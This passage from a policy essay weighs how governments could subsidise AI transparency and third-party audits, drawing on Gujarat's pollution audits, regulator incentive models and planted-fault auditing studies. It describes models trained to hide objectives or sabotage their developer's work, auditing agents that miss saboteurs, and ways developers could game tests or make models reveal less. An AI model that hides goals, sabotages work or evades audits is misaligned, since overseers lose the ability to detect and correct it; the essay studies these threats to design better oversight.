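| Fixed fee from a central fund | Fees from developers that opt in help finance auditors |
| Colleges repeat 20% of readings | Government oversees accredited audit firms |
| Bonus for accuracy in the second year | Not among the four main recommendations |
| The law requires an audit | The fee scheme is voluntary |

Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would be a major improvement. But "neutral" assignment isn't necessarily random, and if officials can match auditors to developers, developers can lobby the officials. The memo itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. That is a good reason to choose auditors at random from a list of qualified ones, as Gujarat's software does.

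The financing should help too, provided that an auditor's income doesn't depend on keeping a particular client happy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar idea, a pooled fund under independent management. If the scheme is voluntary, developers with the most to hide may not join, or may leave after a bad report. Even in Gujarat, where a factory could lose its water and electricity for not submitting an audit, about 30% of the factories in the study didn't submit one in a given year. A government offering a subsidy could solve much of this problem by paying only developers that join and accept whichever auditor they're assigned.

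Accreditation is probably the least valuable part. Gujarat's auditors were already qualified and certified, were subject to rotation, and could lose their certificates, yet they gave false results for more than a quarter of readings. Government oversight could make up for this if it included repeat audits. Without them, a federal certificate might make weak audits more persuasive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than the public.

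### Why bounties for catching unsafe companies fail

A government also has to decide what to pay evaluators for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a "regulatory market", in which governments license private regulators and every AI company has to use one. In the main example, a careful regulator spends money on good tools and staff and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless one saves the money and catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to take safety precautions.

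Paying regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch lets the government pay only for results, but it also leads regulators to become careless. A company that faces a careful regulator will behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounty and can't recover its costs. Once regulators become careless, companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues instead propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that fails to detect an unsafe company. The table applies their formulas to a case in which careful work costs 1 and the government pays 1.2.

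| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator's profit | Bounty: careless regulator's profit | Vigilant: careful regulator's profit | Vigilant: careless regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Vigilant incentives make careful work pay in the top row, where it changes what companies do. The payment has to satisfy

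payment > extra cost of careful work / (1 − *p*²)

where *p* is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. If *p* is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If *p* is 0.5, it has to be at least a third higher than that cost, because a careless regulator will more often keep its money by luck.

The middle row shows that if companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator earns more, so regulators may become complacent until companies notice. In the simulations, many regulators, but not all, became careful where this was most useful. Paying more would attract more careful regulators but would also slow down companies whose products pose little risk.

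The larger difficulty is that the formulas assume the government always finds out what the regulator missed. If it discovers only one missed violation in five, then by the same reasoning the payment must be more than five times the cost of careful work, unless the government can also fine the regulator or withdraw its licence.

Gujarat's 20% rate of repeat checks was a stronger safeguard than it sounds, because each auditor submitted many readings. If an auditor submitted ten, there was about an 89% chance that a college would repeat at least one. At the same 20% rate, an AI evaluator that publishes two or three assessments a year could easily go a year without being checked.

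Gujarat's bonus followed a principle similar to the one in Bova and colleagues' model, which contains no data on real regulators. The bonus rewarded auditors for being right, whether the factory was clean or dirty. A bounty for finding violations might have encouraged them to exaggerate pollution.

### Findings that a second auditor can't repeat

Gujarat's colleges could check the auditors because a chimney reading is easy to repeat. The colleges and auditors used the same standard procedure and equipment at the same outlet. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but if an auditor's readings are consistently lower than the college's at many factories, the auditor is almost certainly wrong.

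The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. A second auditor could easily reproduce an automated explanation score, but that would confirm only the number, not that it measures transparency, because models with random weights can score about as well as trained ones.

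Judgements about risk are more useful but harder to reproduce. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions. If a government paid a bonus for agreement, as Gujarat did, evaluators could earn it by guessing what the next evaluator would say, which would reward conventional opinions even when they were wrong.

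A planted-fault test could avoid this problem, because the examiners already know the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which the principal changes something at random and sees whether the agent reports it. A government could plant a flaw in a model, send in an evaluator and see whether the report mentions it. This would reveal evaluators who lack skill or don't do the work. It would be worse at exposing an evaluator who finds a real flaw and agrees to keep quiet about it, since the government wouldn't know the flaw existed.

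Repeat checks would also need more evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A new evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated settings should stay with a client for longer than a year, though this gives auditor and client more time to become close.

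Every repeat check would require the developer to reveal its secrets to another team, a risk a factory didn't face when a college measured its dust.

These difficulties weaken the case for copying Gujarat's repeat checks exactly. But they make it more important to assign evaluators at random, because a developer gains most from choosing a lenient evaluator when nobody else can check the result.

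## Subsidy designs that resist gaming

A subsidy for AI transparency needs to measure something that has a right answer, just as a measurement of a chimney's emissions does. It also needs rules for setting payments based on the result, keeping parts of the test secret and punishing developers that lie.

### Paying for faults that investigators find

An explanation that merely sounds convincing earns nothing in a planted-fault test. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the programs that grade answers during training, and to hide this goal. Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing what the researchers had planted.

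*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The winning teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but those teams also had the training data, so the game doesn't show how much studying the model's internals contributed.

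A human team can play such a game only once, since afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which won 42% of the time. AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the best extra tool, a second AI that writes many varied openings for the model to continue, the investigator succeeded in 58.0%.

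That tool doesn't look inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave the investigator little help overall, although in one set of attempts they raised its success from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with 720 small models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool for studying its internals. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools improved the accuracy of predictions about its decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

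**A government that pays for finding faults may therefore get better questioning of models rather than better interpretability.** That is fine if it only wants the faults found. If it wants interpretability, it should subtract the success rate that investigators reach by chatting with the model. On AuditBench, a tool that raised success to 58.0% would earn credit for the 22.5 points above that rate.

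The score also has to count false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed in eight clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But of the problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of those were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. AuditBench's scoring is even more lenient, since its investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

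A simple remedy is

score = share of faulty models in which the investigator names the fault − share of clean models in which it reports one

An investigator that raises an alarm about every model can then earn no more than zero.

Anthropic tested its own pre-release checks on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A researcher working with an AI auditing agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only one saboteur, because its overall summary overlooked a few damning conversations among about 2,100. The test was easy because the saboteurs made no special effort to hide. A subsidy that relied entirely on AI investigators would cost less but could miss faults that a person would notice.

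### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A developer could do well at finding planted faults and still miss the ones that arise by accident. The danger is greatest if planting a fault leaves marks that a natural fault wouldn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found such marks by comparing a model's activations before and after researchers trained it on a narrow subject. A developer in a subsidy scheme has its original model, so it could make the same comparison and identify what the examiners had changed.

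Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily interpretability tools found a quirk. Mixing the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how natural faults arise, often made it harder to find. Training a second model on the first model's answers usually made it harder still.

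Planting a fault can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 80 of the Pando models with the original model and found that the 80 were worse at conversation and that their written reasoning looked unnatural. This damage doesn't always make the fault easier to find. One tool, which reads a model's half-formed predictions from its middle layers, tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general ability. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model shows the fault, keeps its abilities and otherwise behaves naturally.

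Some test models may fail even the first of these checks. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour by criteria set in advance. A developer could therefore lose money for missing a fault that the model barely showed.

Planted-fault tests protect well against empty explanations, and several experiments show that they can separate useful tools from useless ones. The evidence for basing subsidies on these tests is weaker, because none of the experiments measured whether investigators who find planted faults also find natural ones. Examiners can make the test more realistic by planting faults in several ways and giving the clean copies some harmless extra training, so that every copy differs from the original. This takes skilled work and access to the developer's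 model weights.

### Sliding scales, baselines and delayed payment

A threshold subsidy might pay $10 million for a score of 80 and nothing for 79, so a developer at 79 could gain $10 million by inflating its score by one point. A sliding scale that pays $250,000 for each point above 60, up to $10 million at 100, cuts that gain to $250,000. It also gives developers a reason to keep improving past 80. It does much less to deter a developer from inventing its whole score.

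The evidence for avoiding thresholds is fairly strong, since refrigerators and washing machines both clustered at the cutoffs on their labels. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) also gives a theoretical reason, citing Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that a payment with a single step works well only if its designer knows the agent's costs and beliefs precisely. A government does not know AI developers' costs or beliefs that precisely.

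A sliding scale pays developers for points they already have. In this example, a developer that scored 75 before the subsidy would collect $3.75 million without improving. The government could instead pay only for gains over last year's score, but a developer would then profit from scoring badly in the first year and releasing its improvements slowly.

The experiments on random models are good evidence that the government should also subtract a randomised baseline from automated explanation scores. However, this makes errors more expensive. In Korznikov and colleagues' mildest test, a score of 0.90 was only 0.03 above the baseline. With that margin, the government would have to pay 30 times as much per point to keep the developer's income the same, so every error in the score would also cost 30 times as much. Subtracting the baseline also can't stop a developer from tuning its tools to beat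 the baseline only on the test.

The government can also hold back part of the money until the company passes later checks. This helps against falsification and tools that stop working after the test. It is more reliable than a clawback, since a company that closes can't collect the rest. The cost falls mainly on small companies. If the government holds back $4 million of a $10 million payment for two years, a start-up that borrows at 10% a year will value that part at only about $3.3 million. No experiment has tested delayed payment for AI, so the case for it rests on experience elsewhere and common sense.

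### How much of the test to reveal

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would choose. Held-out tests follow the same logic. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American students did better on skills that had made up a larger share of earlier state tests, which suggests that teachers concentrated on those skills. If an AI test used the same kinds of fault every year, developers would probably concentrate on those too.

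Rotating the faults makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but each new fault requires training and checking another model. The faults are also hard to keep secret. While preparing their stroke experiment, Liu and Yang discovered that their tool's error messages could reveal the layer of code that added the flaws. They fixed this before the first attempt, but a developer with millions of dollars at stake would look hard for a similar leak.

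Another idea is to keep secret how much each part of the test counts. Ederer and colleagues model an agent who knows which of two tasks is easier and a principal who wants both done. If the agent knows the weights, it concentrates too much on the easier task. If the principal randomly chooses which task will earn more, without revealing the choice, a cautious agent does some of both as insurance.

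Keeping the weights on different tests secret works only if the company being paid dislikes risk enough, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to worry about the risk in a $10 million payment. Suppose two tests count for either 80% and 20% or 20% and 80%, with equal probability. A company that cares only about its average payment will behave as if each test counts for half, so the government could get the same result by announcing equal weights. Secret weights would have more effect on small companies, which are also the least able to bear the risk. The support for secret weights is entirely theoretical.

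Announcing exactly what a test covers can be better than leaving it vague. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares a test to police on a road. If there are few police and drivers don't know where they are, the risk of being caught may be too small to slow anyone down, but drivers who know where the police are will at least slow down there. The paper concludes that people who find learning difficult should know the exact requirements. A small developer with no interpretability team might likewise ignore a vague test but work towards a specific one.

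Keeping a measure secret can also hide its flaws. Anyone could run SAEBench, so Chanin could show that two of its measures gave better tools lower scores. If officials had kept the benchmark secret to prevent gaming, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for years. Developers can also use fear of gaming or loss of trade secrets as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Publishing a detail about a test helps developers game it only if they can easily change what the test measures and the change raises their score without adding real insight. Publishing a test's error rate, for example, doesn't help them do this.

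Computer security has dealt with the trade-off between secrecy and openness for decades. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but that depending on secrecy gives the system's owners false confidence. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the owner first and publish it later. A subsidy program could similarly publish its scoring rules from the start, keep the next round's test items secret, and release each item after its last use. Outsiders could then criticize the overall method, while developers would still have to prepare for faults they hadn't seen.

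### How large the penalty has to be

None of these choices will deter a company that is willing to lie, unless lying is likely to cost more than it earns. Suppose a developer can get a $10 million subsidy only by cheating, and the cheating itself costs nothing. Its gain disappears when

total loss if caught = subsidy / (audit rate × detection rate)

If the government audits 10% of developers and an audit detects cheating 80% of the time, a developer that cheats has an 8% chance of getting caught. To cancel the expected gain from cheating, the total loss when caught must then reach $125 million, which means adding $115 million in fines and other losses to the $10 million clawback. With a clawback alone, the developer would expect to keep $9.2 million.

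| Audit rate | Detection rate | Chance of getting caught | Total loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8% | $125 million |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | $25 million |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | $12.5 million |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | $250 million |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | $50 million |

The calculation is simple, but nobody knows the detection rate for AI. An auditor who can compare the submitted model with the one on sale can easily catch a developer that submits a different model. Subtler falsification might escape far more often. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for misleading safety claims would be much too low in every row.

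Large fines also frighten honest companies. If auditors wrongly accuse 5% of the honest developers they check, an honest developer faces an expected loss of $625,000 in the first row (10% × 5% × $125 million). The expected loss is the same in the second row, because audits are five times as common and the penalty is a fifth as large. More accurate audits would reduce the expected loss. More frequent audits with smaller penalties don't reduce it, but they make each mistake less ruinous, which matters to a small company that could survive a $25 million penalty but not a $125 million one.

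A government that can't afford many audits could concentrate them. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of intense surveillance can be the best way for police to minimise crime. Suppose the government can audit only 10% of developers, and the law limits the total loss for a developer caught cheating to $25 million. If the government spreads the audits evenly, cheating is profitable for everyone. If it picks a fifth of the developers at random, tells them so and audits half of them, cheating becomes unprofitable for that whole group. But the other four fifths would know they wouldn't be audited that year, so this is a poor substitute for more audits.

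Even the largest penalty does nothing about test preparation or truthful relabelling, since neither breaks a rule.

### Funding access or verified behaviour instead

A government could avoid scores and instead help outsiders study AI models directly. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) recommend steady funding for open interpretability research, computing power reserved for it, and a technical standard for access. They point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that lets researchers run their own code next to a model and examine its internal calculations without being able to copy its weights. They have a stake in the proposal, since Bau directs that system and two co-authors helped found Goodfire and Transluce, which do this kind of research.

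A subsidy for research access gives developers no score to inflate, but they can make the access nearly useless by offering an old model, strict limits or long delays. A government could reduce this by paying for each hour that outside researchers spend using the current model's internals, though that would add security costs and some risk of theft. Open research has a good record of exposing bad measures. For example, Heap and colleagues could compare trained and randomly initialized versions of Pythia because its makers had released the weights. There is less evidence that access leads companies to build models that are easier to understand.

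The other alternative is to reward safe behaviour instead of openness. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding a model's internals is useful evidence but shouldn't decide whether a hospital or bank may use the model. Patients trust surgeons without understanding how their brains work, because examinations, monitoring, liability and the threat of losing a licence keep surgeons competent. The paper also cites a clinical experiment with a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internals registered a hazard and how well its answers reflected it.

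Under one proposal, each use of an AI system would have to meet six requirements: a defined area of use, independently checkable outputs, monitoring after release, a named responsible organisation, a way for people to appeal, and rules for withdrawing permission. Good results on some requirements couldn't make up for missing another. Paying developers for how their systems behave in real use would be like paying carmakers according to on-board meters, and it would stop developers from profiting from explanations nobody needs.

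Several of the requirements can still turn into paperwork. A developer could write a monitoring plan, name a responsible executive and set up an appeals address without making anything safer. Monitoring is rare even in medicine, where one review found that only 9.0% of documents for approved AI devices included a forward-looking study of performance after release. Ordinary monitoring could also miss a model that behaves well for years and deceives people only in an unusual situation. This risk is one of the main reasons to study a model's internals. Verified behaviour is therefore a good basis for deciding where people may use a model, but planted-fault tests are a better basis for subsidising work to understand it.

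### A sample scheme

The scheme below pays developers for an "investigation kit", meaning the tools, explanations and access that help outsiders find faults in a model. The dollar figures are placeholders, since nobody has estimated what a point is worth.

1. **Submission.** The developer hands over its kit and the version of the model it sells. It can't change either during the test.
2. **Planted faults.** Examiners make 60 altered copies of the model. They plant a fault in 40 and give the other 20 only harmless training. They confirm that each fault really appears, then seal the answers.
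3. **Comparison.** Randomly assigned investigators, paid from a central fund, examine the copies. Half use the kit, and half have only chat access and public tools. The first result is how much the kit improves the score for faults found minus false alarms.
4. **Predictions.** Other outsiders use the developer's explanations to predict the model's behaviour on 200 held-out inputs, including some on which it behaves unexpectedly. The second result is how much better they do than people without the explanations.
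5. **Payment.** The government averages the two results and pays $250,000 per percentage point, up to $10 million a year. It pays 60% at once and the rest after two years, if the kit still works on new faults in the version then on sale.
6. **Audits.** Auditors check half of the claims. A developer that made a false claim loses 2.5 times its subsidy, including repayment.

Suppose investigators with the kit find 60% of the faults and raise false alarms about 10% of the clean copies, for a score of 50. Those without it find 35%, with the same rate of false alarms, and score 25, so the kit adds 25 points. If the explanations raise correct predictions from 50% to 65%, a gain of 15 points, the two gains average 20 points and the developer earns $5 million, $2 million of it after two years.

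If one investigator with the kit and one without it examined each copy, luck alone would typically move the first result by about 14 points. AI investigators could repeat the work cheaply, and sixteen attempts per copy, as in AuditBench, would reduce that variation to less than 4 points for the chosen set of faults. People would still have to check a sample, given how many saboteurs Anthropic's agent missed.

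The scheme also needs a rule for retiring its measures. Each year, examiners would collect natural faults that users had discovered since release, then give new investigators the model as it was on release day and see whether the kit helped them find those faults. If the kits added 20 points on planted faults but only 10 on natural ones, the price per point would fall by half for the next year. If less than a quarter of the gain carried over for two years in a row, the payments would stop.

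Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends that every major evaluation expire unless regular reviews confirm that it still works. In this scheme, the measures would expire after three years unless evaluators who hadn't designed them approved an extension. A review would come sooner if scores suddenly approached the maximum, nearly all developers scored the same, or test items turned up in training data. The expiry date may matter more than the formula, because with only a handful of developers, examiners would have to pool several years of natural faults to get a reliable answer.

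### What a developer's lawyer would try

A good lawyer would look for ways to collect the money without breaking the rules.

| Rule | Lawful way around it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submits a version it sells | Sell that version to a few customers and a newer one to everyone else | Multiply the payment by the tested version's share of use |
| Examiners alter copies of the model | Put a tool in the kit that compares each copy with the original | Ban comparisons with the original |
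| Payment stops at $10 million a year | License the model to partners that each apply separately | Apply one limit to a model and everything derived from it |
| False claims cost 2.5 times the subsidy | Apply through a subsidiary with no assets | Require a guarantee from the parent company |
| The government can cut the price or end the scheme | Sue for the income the developer expected | Put the price formula and expiry date in every contract |

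The comparison in the third step has a more serious weakness, because the kit earns more if investigators without it do badly. The developer could train its model to reveal less in ordinary conversation and include a way around this in the kit. It would then collect public money for making its model harder for everyone else to understand. The government could deduct any fall in the comparison group's score since the previous version. But a developer could make the change before its first application, and could plausibly attribute a later fall to the model becoming more complex.

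The lawyer would also appeal, arguing that a missed fault hardly appeared or that a "false alarm" was a real problem the examiners hadn't noticed. Some of these appeals would be justified, as the weak AuditBench models and the small irregularities in the stroke models suggest. To defend its decision, the government would have to show how it planted and checked the fault, so developers could learn something about the next test from each appeal. An independent arbitrator could examine the evidence in private, and the examiners could retire any fault involved in an appeal. A company with a large legal budget could still use up faults faster than the examiners could make them, unless it had to pay for replacements whenever it lost.
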